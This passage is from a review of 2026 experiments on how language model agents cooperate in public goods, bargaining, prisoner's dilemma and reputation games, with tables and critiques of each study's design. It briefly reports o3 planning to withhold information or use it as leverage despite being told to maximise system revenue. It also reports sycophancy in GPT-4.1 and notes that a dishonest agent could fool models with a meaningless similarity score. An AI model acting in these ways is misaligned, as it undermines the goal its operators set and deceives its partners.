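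The choice of game matters at least as much. No experiment here measured a full contribution schedule for the most recent models in an ordinary public goods game, where contributions are equally useful whatever others do. The collective-risk game can't fill this gap, because GPT-5.6 Luna's low contributions beside generous partners could mean that it takes advantage of generosity in general, or only that it doesn't contribute toward a target the group will reach anyway.

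Prompts can change both how much agents give and how they respond to others. Adding one sentence about the long run made Qwen3-8B a more reliable partner to those who cooperated. In the collective-risk game, telling agents that only their own final cash mattered cut Claude's contributions from 18 units to almost nothing when there was no risk of disaster, but Claude still gave its fair share when the risk was 10 percent. Messages raised the share of decisions in which Grok 3 gave something from under 5 percent to 95 percent, even among its own copies. An agent's owner usually writes its prompt privately, so a partner that knows which model it faces still can't tell whether the agent will reciprocate. The partner has to learn that from the agent's past actions, if it can see them.

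## Experiments that change what agents can see

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language model agents give more to a public good when they can see what each of the others gave. In one, showing individual contributions cut giving by more than half. In the other, it prevented giving from declining. Both used groups of ten and told every agent at least its group's total or average contribution, so the conflicting results concern the effect of showing individual contributions as well.

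### One small model in six games

Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters play six games of 20 rounds each. After the first round, they added between 0 and 90 one-way links, each letting one agent see another's past actions, and kept them in place until the end. They tested seven totals with links drawn at random. They also tried four designed networks and varied whether the information arrived early or late. They ran each combination 12 times, for a total of 1,080 episodes, or complete plays of a game.

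| Game | What each agent decides | Group score, no links | Group score, all 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a sure 10, or pay 8 to try an unknown option that is worth 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | Pick a number so that the group's total hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | Take a sure 12, or get 20 if all ten agents take the risk | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Contribute up to 20 tokens at a return of 0.5 | 9,299 | 5,514 |
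| Threshold public goods | Contribute to a project that pays only once the group has given 800 tokens | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Stay home for 1, or go out for 10 if fewer than seven go and −2 otherwise | 192 | 125 |

Each score is the sum of all the agents' payoffs, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. In sum guessing, the score is negative because it measures distance from the target. More links raised the score in the discovery and sum-guessing games, lowered it in three others, and made no significant difference in the stag hunt, where agents coordinated well anyway. Ilami and Heydari argue that visibility spreads whatever agents are already inclined to do, which helps when the individually attractive action is also good for the group and hurts otherwise.

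The pattern is neat, but it comes from only six games and one model. Ilami and Heydari compare the three games of each kind and get a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with three games on each side. They also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about other versions of these games.

The result for the public goods game is strong on its own. In each round, the group's total payoff is 200 tokens plus 4 for every token contributed, so readers can calculate the average contribution from the scores.

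| Links | Group score | Average contribution, out of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,299 | 13.1 |
| 25 | 8,735 | 12.0 |
| 70 | 6,204 | 7.1 |
| 90 | 5,514 | 5.7 |

With 25 links, each agent sees two or three others, and the group gives only about one token less per agent. Most of the drop in giving occurs between 25 and 70 links. Even for this model, though, full visibility doesn't always coincide with low giving. Teo's groups of four also saw every contribution, and they ended up giving 15.6 tokens out of 20.

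### Agents follow the peers they see

To explain these results, Ilami and Heydari use a standard model of imitation, in which each agent's next action is a weighted average of three things:

next action = (1 − η − κ) × own last action + κ × average of observed peers + η × target

Here κ is how strongly an agent imitates its peers, and η is how strongly it is pulled towards a target set by the game. In a public goods game, that target might be giving nothing. Suppose κ is 0.4, η is 0.1 and the target is 0. An agent that gave 12 tokens and saw its peers give 6 on average would then give 0.5 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 tokens in the next round.

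To test whether agents imitate their peers, the researchers measured how each agent's action changed from one round to the next, and compared the effect of the peers it could see with the effect of those it couldn't. The test is convincing because most of the networks were random, so the two sets of peers should otherwise have been alike. In the public goods game, an agent gave 0.38 tokens more for each extra token its visible peers had given on average, and it barely responded to the others. Agents also followed visible peers in four of the other games. In the bar game, they did the opposite of what their visible peers had done, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid a crowd.

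So the agents do follow each other, but this alone can't explain why giving fell. Suppose five agents give 16 tokens and five give 10, for an average of 13. If every agent sees all the others and moves 40 percent of the way towards their average, the high givers drop to about 14.7 and the low givers rise to about 11.3, which leaves the overall average at 13. The pull towards the target is the same with or without links, so the formula predicts the same average contribution with 90 links as with none.

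Something else must be lowering contributions. Agents may follow low givers more readily than high givers, or a list of individual contributions may draw attention to the option of keeping more. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes that agents respond equally to peers who gave more than they did and peers who gave less. Ilami and Heydari logged every decision, so estimating the two responses separately would be easy.

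The threshold game is harder to interpret. The score fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and then dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that a few links spread free riding, that more links help the group coordinate on reaching the threshold, and that free riding becomes dominant again at full visibility. They may be right, but the dip at 40 could be partly chance. Scores varied much more between runs at intermediate numbers of links, and all four designed networks with 40 links scored higher than the random ones, at 3,110 to 3,567. The low score at full visibility is better supported, since the overall downward trend is statistically significant.

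### The arrangement of links

The designed networks all had 40 links, so they differed only in who saw whom. The worst-performing network, the "barbell", had two clusters of agents joined by a narrow bridge, and nearly everyone saw only their own cluster. Groups in the barbell scored 13 percent lower than groups in the best network in the threshold game, 30 percent lower in the public goods game and 33 percent lower in the bar game. The arrangement made no significant difference in the stag hunt or sum guessing, and it changed the score by less than 2 percent in the discovery game.

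| Network with 40 links | Average contribution in the public goods game |
|---|---|
| Hub (a few agents have many links) | 12.3 |
| Regular (everyone sees the same number of peers) | 12.1 |
| Expander (well mixed) | 10.7 |
| Barbell (two clusters) | 7.1 |

The most informative comparison is between the regular network and the barbell. In both, each agent saw about four peers, but agents gave 12.1 tokens in the regular network and 7.1 in the barbell. Ilami and Heydari think low giving becomes entrenched in a cluster whose members mostly watch each other, though they acknowledge the networks differ in several ways.

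They describe this as a reversal of a result from evolutionary game theory, in which clusters protect cooperators. I think "reversal" is too strong, because the earlier result is about who plays with whom. In that result, clustered cooperators do well because they share the benefits mainly with each other. In this experiment, the clusters affected only what agents saw. All ten agents shared one pool, so a generous cluster got no more from it than a stingy one.

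### Group averages and named contributions

Hu and colleagues found that visibility helped. They ran 108 sessions with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, using one model per group. After each round, agents saw either the group's average contribution or each player's contribution. In two-thirds of the sessions, one or two of the ten players were bots that always gave everything. Half of the groups knew the game would last ten rounds, and the other half expected it to continue indefinitely.

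When agents saw only the average contribution, they started by giving about 55 percent of their wealth, and the share fell by 3.1 percentage points a round, to about 27 percent by the tenth. Showing who contributed what added 3.1 points a round, which cancelled out the decline and kept the share at about 55 percent. Adding one bot had nearly the same effect (+2.9 points a round), and adding two had a larger one (+4.3).

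The 3.1-point effect is best read as an estimate for DeepSeek-V3 in groups without bots, because the statistical model allows effects to differ between language models and uses DeepSeek-V3 as its reference. GPT-4.1's contributions started higher than DeepSeek's and fell faster, by about 4.5 points a round, while Gemini's rose by about 1.3 points a round without any intervention.

The effect is also less certain than its very low p-value suggests. Hu and colleagues ran each combination of conditions only three times. Their statistical model gives each session its own average level but not its own trend, which tends to exaggerate confidence in differences between trends. They also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's replies nearly deterministic. Ten copies of a model with the same prompt and wealth will then tend to give the same amount, so in groups without bots the individual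 contributions may often have been similar. If so, agents could learn little more from seeing each contribution than from seeing the average.

### GPT-4.1 under public view

Hu and colleagues also asked each agent what it expected the others to give. This let them split each contribution into what the others actually gave, the error in the agent's expectation, and the gap between the contribution and the expectation. For example, if the others give 60 percent and an agent expects 50 but gives 40, the error and the gap are both −10.

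With two bots in the group, the gap between what agents gave and what they expected others to give became about 4 points more negative. Hu and colleagues call this moral hazard, meaning that the bots made it safe for others to free-ride. A simpler explanation is that the bots raise the average contribution. An agent that always gives 80 percent of what it expects from others has a gap of −10 when it expects 50 and −14 when it expects 70, so the gap grows even if the agent's attitude hasn't changed.

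GPT-4.1 was an exception. It usually gave less than it expected from others, but it gave more when it played with two bots and contributions were named. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon" effect and attribute it to sycophancy, a tendency to seek approval that models can pick up in training. But with named contributions, GPT-4.1 could also see that two players gave everything in every round, which an average would hide. It may therefore have been following their example rather than trying to look good. Showing it the bots' contributions while keeping its own private would separate these explanations.

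After the tenth round, each agent played once more with "9 new strangers" and no bots, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Having played with bots earlier made no significant difference to how much agents gave. DeepSeek gave about 4.1 tokens out of 10, Gemini gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their group's norm without adopting it.

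The test doesn't rule out reciprocity, because a reciprocator would behave in the same way. Someone who gives because the people around them give has no particular reason to give to strangers whose behaviour they know nothing about. The results for GPT-4.1 also don't fit the sycophancy explanation well. Agents that had played with two bots and named contributions gave the strangers about two tokens more than the other conditions would predict, even though nobody had seen how they behaved towards strangers before. If they had only been performing for an audience, the extra giving should have disappeared.

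### Why the two experiments disagree

An agent that responds only to the others' average should give the same amount with or without the list, because it knows the average either way. Ordinary conditional cooperation therefore can't explain either result. The list must have some other effect on agents, and the experiments differ in many ways that could change that effect.

| | Ilami and Heydari | Hu and colleagues |
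|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Return per token | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rounds | 20 | 10 |
| Stake in each round | 20 new tokens | Everything the agent has earned so far, starting from 10 tokens |
| Giving without the list | 66% on average over the game | About 55% at first, then usually falling |
| Bots that always give | None | In two-thirds of sessions |
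| Temperature | 0.7 | 0 |
| Runs of each combination | 12 | 3 |
| Effect of the list | Average giving falls to 29% | Decline stops |

Some of these differences probably have little influence on the direction of the effect. A higher return usually makes people contribute more, so it might explain why Ilami and Heydari's agents gave so much without links. Their contributions then had more room to fall, but the higher return doesn't explain why they fell. Extra rounds give a trend more time to develop but don't determine its direction. The number of runs affects how reliable each result is, and Ilami and Heydari's is clearly more reliable.

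The choice of model could easily change the direction of the effect of visibility. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran a public goods game with eleven models and found that contributions rose in seven, stayed level in three and fell in one. Models that behave so differently under the same rules may well react differently to a list of other agents' actions.

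Carried-over wealth has received less attention, but it changes the game substantially. In Ilami and Heydari's version, a contributed token returns 0.5 to the agent and nothing more. In Hu and colleagues' version, it returns 0.3 at once and also makes the other nine players richer by 2.7 tokens in total. If those players always give 55 percent of their wealth, they give about 1.5 tokens more in the next round, which returns another 0.45 to the contributor. Their wealth grows again, so the round after that returns another 0.86. After three rounds, the contributor has received about 1.6 tokens for the one it gave.

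So an agent can recover what it contributes even if nobody responds to it, as long as the others keep giving and at least two more rounds remain. If a group gives 55 percent, its wealth more than doubles every round, and each member would go from 10 tokens to over 16,000 by the end. In Ilami and Heydari's terms, individual and collective interests mostly align until the last few rounds. Their theory predicts that visibility should help in such games, so the two results may be consistent. But these incentives can't be the full explanation, because they were the same when agents saw only the average, and giving still declined for two of the three models.

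The agents also saw different examples. At a temperature of 0.7, copies of a model give different amounts, so a list shows some peers who give little. At a temperature of zero, most copies probably gave similar amounts, and the players who stood out in most sessions were bots that gave everything. If agents imitate whoever stands out, the first kind of list would lead them to give less and the second to give more.

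Finally, being observed may have made agents more generous, since only the agents in Hu and colleagues' study could tell that others would see what they gave.

### An experiment that would decide

A single experiment could test most of these explanations. It would run Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4.1 under the same rules, with ten agents, a return of 0.4, 15 rounds, a temperature of 0.7 and no bots. Half of the groups would get new tokens each round, and half would carry their wealth over. Within each half, researchers would independently vary whether agents see individual contributions and whether they are told that others will see theirs. Running each of the 16 combinations 12 times would take 192 games, less than a fifth of the number Ilami and Heydari ran.

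| If the disagreement comes from | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The model | Seeing the list lowers Qwen's giving and raises GPT-4.1's, whether or not wealth carries over |
| Carried-over wealth | Seeing the list raises giving in both models when wealth carries over, and lowers it when it doesn't |
| Being observed | Agents give more when they know that others will see their contribution, even if they see only the average themselves |

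If seeing the list lowered giving in every combination, the next step would be to test the bots and the temperature setting. Of the three explanations in the table, carried-over wealth seems the best to test first, because changing it takes one line of code and it gives the most specific prediction.

Such an experiment should also show agents what their peers earned, which neither of these experiments did. Among people, showing individual earnings lowers contributions, while showing individual choices raises them somewhat. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* gives agents the full history of every player's actions and payoffs, so it can't separate the two effects.

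### Hiding teammates' results

The closest test of showing earnings comes from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, in which Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the system's total revenue, so no agent had a reason to refuse a request. If all agents shared freely, they would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

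Agents normally saw a board with everyone's revenue. In the "limited visibility" condition, Yadav and colleagues removed this board, along with public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts.

| Model | Tasks completed, normal view | Tasks completed, limited view | Share of requests answered, normal → limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 25 | 77% → 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 117 | 45% → 58% |
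| o3-mini | 103 | 133 | 95% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 118 | 52% → 45% |
| o3 | 34 | 42 | 60% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 64 | 66% → 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 162 | 108% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 112 | 88% → 71% |

(A share above 100 percent means that agents also sent information nobody had asked for.)

Four models clearly completed more tasks with less information. o3's gain and Claude Sonnet 4's loss were within the variation between runs. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hiding peers' revenue made some models less competitive, while Claude may have relied on public signs of progress.

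The last column fits that explanation for GPT-5-mini but not for most of the other models. DeepSeek-R1 completed 26 percent more tasks while answering a smaller share of requests. GPT-4.1-mini answered about the same share as before, and much of its improvement came from submitting tasks once it had the information it needed. A shorter, less cluttered prompt could have had the same effect.

Removing agents' earlier thoughts also makes the results harder to interpret. In the normal condition, 39 percent of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. An agent that can't read its old plans may bargain less for that reason alone. Removing only the revenue board would be a much better test of whether comparison with peers makes agents less helpful.

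### Revealing what a partner wants

Agents that trade or bargain need to know something about what the other side wants, but that knowledge also helps them take more for themselves. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of this information ten frontier models had, with each model playing against copies of itself under instructions to maximise its own gains. The "coarse" condition gave agents a rough signal, such as how the partner ranked two goods, and the "full" condition gave them the exact values and costs.

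When two agents traded two types of goods, full information raised total gains from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 69 to 79 percent for GPT-6 Luna, but lowered them from 98 to 91 percent for GPT-6 Sol. The models whose total gains fell had usually found good trades already, so the exact values mostly helped them bargain harder. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but shrank the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such offers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 of them per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 23.

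The losses were largest in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer. If they know only their own figures, the seller might ask for 50 and the buyer offer 80, and they trade at 65. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for 85 and the buyer offer 45, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 50. Something like this seems to have happened with several models. Full information cut realised gains from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97 to 62 percent for Grok 4.7 and from 97 to 78 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than 2 points.

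In one-to-one bargaining over a price, full information could lead to more deals but less even ones. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 percent. But the average score for a deal fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Longer conversations led to fairer deals for several models, and with six messages full information improved the overall result for seven of the ten models.

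Exact values became more useful as the trading problem got harder. With ten types of goods, full information increased the gains of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. Giving the exact values to a mediator that proposed trades also worked very well, even in markets where agents did better with coarse information when they negotiated directly. An operator can therefore use detailed information to find good trades without showing it to the negotiators.

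These experiments show agents what their partners want rather than what their partners have done, so they don't test reciprocity. They do show that the effect of disclosure varies between current frontier models and even between two models from the same company. The effect of showing past actions probably varies at least as much.

### Reading a partner's strategy

Agents could also publish the rules they intend to follow, which would let others respond to their intentions before they have any history. Glass (2026) tested this in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* with nine strategies written in plain English. In each encounter, one player read the other's strategy and then decided whether to split 60 units equally or take everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out which choice the deciding player's strategy implied.

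| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.4 |

The other four strategies were also conditional and scored between 53 and 56. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous did poorly because three of the conditional strategies took everything from it. The coalition, for instance, punishes unconditional givers because they support selfish players, while Chivalry punishes anyone who exploits such givers. Readers can make these judgements because a published strategy lets them work out how its owner would treat other players, much as a higher-order record would.

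Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on at least 78 of the 81 pairings, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on which model reads the texts. The results do depend on which strategies take part and on the payoffs. Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, which makes the loss from sharing small enough that being shared with once makes up for sharing five times.

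The larger limitation is that the published text determines what a player does. A real agent could publish the Mirror strategy but follow Selfish, and its partners would find out only from its actions. Published strategies could help agents decide how to treat a newcomer, but the agents would need a way to check that the newcomer follows the strategy it published.

### Similarity as a substitute for a record

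Agents may also cooperate if they believe their partner thinks like them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The reasoning in favour of cooperating is that a similar partner will probably make the same choice. In a donation game, suppose that a partner who would otherwise defect will cooperate with probability *p* if the agent does. Cooperating then earns *pb* − *c* on average and defecting earns 0, so cooperating is better when

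*p* > *c*/*b*

This condition has the same form as the conditions for reciprocity, but similarity replaces the probability of another round or of a known reputation. With a benefit of 20 and a cost of 10, the threshold is 50 percent similarity. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's. Kundu and colleagues found the same objection in some models' responses. GPT-5.4 mini treated its partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100 percent similarity.

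Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent, and most of them switched by 60 to 80 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of cases, but went back to defecting at higher scores. The effect was much weaker in games with more than two players.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher similarity scores even when Kundu and colleagues told them that the scores were based on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. A dishonest agent could exploit this by advertising a meaningless score.

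Genuine similarity scores also depend heavily on whether researchers or the models themselves calculate them. Kundu and colleagues compared models' answers to the same very difficult exam questions in two ways, then had the models play each other. When the researchers calculated similarity from how often the answers agreed, the scores were low and nearly all the models defected. The average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and earned an average of 1.62.

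## Experiments with reputation among agents that meet as strangers

When agents change partners every round, they can't repay a favour or punish a refusal themselves, so cooperation depends on records of past actions or on reports from others. So far, plain records have raised cooperation modestly among language model agents, while gossip has brought several models close to full cooperation. The two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways, so the gap is hard to interpret.

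### Donations over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early test in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Before deciding how much to give, a donor saw what the recipient had last done as a donor, how that recipient's partner had behaved before that, and so on. The test ran for ten generations. At the end of each generation, the richer agents survived and new agents drew on the survivors' strategies.

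Each society consisted of copies of one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more on average than Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than GPT-4o agents. Only Claude agents benefited when agents could spend their own resources to reduce another agent's. Selecting the richest agents should favour those that take without giving, so generosity can spread only if donors withhold help from them. Claude's success therefore suggests that its agents were using the records.

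All three models are now obsolete, and results varied between runs of the same model. Zhu and colleagues argue that cooperation in this experiment depended on favourable starting conditions. The design also can't show how records would work between different models, because agents only met copies of themselves.

### Records compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* tested records in a mixed population. The six contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0" and "A1". The models played four games:

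- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A lone defector earned 3 and a lone cooperator nothing.
- In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earned 10 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did.
- The public goods game had three players and a return of 0.5.
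- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. Both received the price if they matched. Otherwise, the cheaper seller got the lower price plus 2 and the other got the lower price minus 2, so each had a reason to undercut.

In the reputation conditions, agents saw either a first-order or a higher-order record of their new partner, covering the last three rounds.

Two other mechanisms, mediators and contracts, didn't rely on history. A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract attaches payments to actions. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes the better choice if each defector has to pay the other player more than 1 point. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

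The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is the average if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| New partners, first-order records | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
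| New partners, higher-order records | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores are also the share of cooperative moves, with early rounds counting more. With first-order records, agents therefore cooperated about 41 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 17 percent in the public goods game.

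A model's own score is harder to interpret because it depends on which agents it met. With higher-order records, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.95 points a round in the public goods game. A player who never contributes earns at least 1 point a round, so Gemini must have been contributing while others free-rode on its contributions.

*CoopEval* also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned more. This raised the score to 0.99 or higher for repeated play, mediators and contracts. The method needs a separate payoff for every match-up of models, which games with constantly changing partners don't provide, so we don't know whether the same switching would raise or lower the score for reputation.

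### Why the records did poorly

The agents punished defection reliably but didn't reward cooperation. With either kind of record, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose agents cooperate with 85 percent of partners who cooperated last time and with 10 percent of those who defected. (These rates are invented.) If a share *x* of agents cooperates in one round, the share in the next is 0.85*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*), which settles at

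*x* = 0.10 / (1 − 0.85 + 0.10) = 0.40

If agents instead cooperated with 97 percent of those who had just cooperated, the share would settle at 77 percent. These shares happen to be close to the scores for first-order records and for repeated play in the prisoner's dilemma. A modest reluctance to reward good partners can therefore greatly reduce cooperation, because each refusal gives the next partner a reason to refuse too.

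Higher-order records could in principle prevent this by showing which refusals were justified. Their lower average score suggests that they made things worse, but almost two-thirds of the difference comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, *CoopEval* also varied the number of past rounds shown and the chance of another round, and higher-order records did better in two of the five settings.

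| Past rounds shown | Chance of another round | First-order records | Higher-order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Two rounds of history worked better than three or four, though four was no worse than three. One explanation is that models handle long histories badly. The example prompt in *CoopEval* makes this plausible, because it nests the history of each partner inside the history of the agent that met them, so the same encounter can appear several times. In the example, Agent 10 defected once, in round 8, and then cooperated twice. The defection appears four times and each act of cooperation only twice. An agent influenced by the number of mentions would judge Agent 10 more harshly than its behaviour justified.

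With first-order records, cooperation fell steadily as the chance of another round rose, even though a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable. This could be partly due to the scoring. The researchers played a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main experiments, instead of ending games at random, and gave later rounds less weight. The first round makes up about 30 percent of the score when the stated chance of another round is 70 percent, but little more than 10 percent when it is 90 percent. If agents are fairly cooperative at first, when their partners have no history, and less so later, the score will be higher at 70 percent even if they ignore the stated chance. Unweighted cooperation rates for each round would show whether this happened.

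In the example prompts, the history for repeated play lists only actions, while the reputation history also lists the points each player received. Agents given the reputation history can therefore see that a defector got 3 points and its victim got none. Among people, showing individual earnings lowers contributions to public goods, so some of the gap between direct and indirect reciprocity could come from showing the points.

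The comparison with single-round play has a similar problem. Records seem to raise the average score from 0.07 to as much as 0.32, but the agents with records also expected further rounds. *CoopEval* had no condition with changing partners and further rounds but no records, so it can't show how much of the increase the records caused.

The models could cooperate with strangers when the incentives made it easier. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperative partner, both kinds of record produced average payoffs of about 4.9 out of 5, more than repeated play, mediators or contracts achieved. The records therefore didn't confuse the models so much that they couldn't cooperate at all, and the models had trouble when cooperating meant giving up some of their own payoff.

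This differs from what Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels found with people, who gave more when they knew a recipient's last action and more still when they knew its context. *CoopEval* also contrasts its results with *Direct vs Indirect Reciprocity*, a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues in which people tended to give more in the indirect condition than in the direct one. That comparison is loose, because "indirect" there meant passing help on to someone else after receiving it, which requires no record of the recipient. GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of decisions made with records. It found reciprocity occasionally in repeated play but not in the reputation conditions.

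### Reputation as a ready-made label

Researchers can also summarise a partner's past for an agent instead of only listing the partner's actions. Jung and colleagues had small open-weight models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The prompt gave the stranger's public score (high, medium or low) and a short history. They measured sensitivity to reputation as how much more often a model cooperated with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones.

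They also varied whether the agent's own choice would be public. In one condition, the prompt said that the choice would change the agent's public score and that future opponents would see it. In the other, it said that the choice was anonymous and nobody would record it. Comparing the conditions can show whether a model cooperates partly to protect its own reputation.

Defecting always earns more in a single round of this game, and in the private condition no later partner would find out, so a purely selfish agent would defect even against a partner with an excellent score. A designer who gives a selfish agent a detailed record of its partner but keeps no record of the agent itself may get little cooperation from it.

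*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) shows how models weigh a partner's label against their own experience with that partner. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one scripted partner. Before the game, the prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. The partner then played a generous or an extortionate strategy, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face showing an emotion such as joy, regret or anger. Because each model kept the same partner throughout the game, the study didn't test whether records can sustain cooperation among strangers.

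In the first experiment, with Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, players cooperated 58.5 percent of the time with partners who had good reputations and 33.4 percent of the time with those who had bad ones. These averages include a group of people who had played the same game. For every model, the partner's actual strategy mattered more than its reputation, but GPT-4o relied on reputation almost as heavily as on strategy. Claude and Gemini were better than GPT-4o at correcting their first impressions.

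| | Effect of partner's strategy | Effect of reputation | Effect of facial expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each number is the share of the variation in cooperation that a factor accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors. People differ from each other much more than runs of one model do, which shrinks the share that any single factor can explain. The last row therefore doesn't show that people barely care about reputation.

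The second experiment used three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. According to de Melo and colleagues, these relied mainly on strategy and reputation, and facial expressions influenced them only under some conditions. Their behaviour in the last round ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection, so a good reputation and 19 rounds of good behaviour did not guarantee cooperation at the end.

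### Letting recipients gossip

Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN in which recipients report on donors. After each donation or refusal, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of up to 150 words. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read. A later donor gets this log, a memory of its own encounters, and its notes from reflecting on how to increase its payoff. Agents in the comparison groups chose their actions the same way but had no log.

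In the main experiment, donating cost 1 unit and gave the recipient 5. Nine agents played for 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, so every agent met each of the others once and made only four decisions as a donor. The prompt nevertheless described the game as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99. It also instructed agents to be self-interested and far-sighted, and reminded them how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

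The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from a version in which recipients could send only a 1 or a 0.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% | 20% |
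| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 47% | 26% |
| Average | 6% | 86% | 19% | 77% | 43% |

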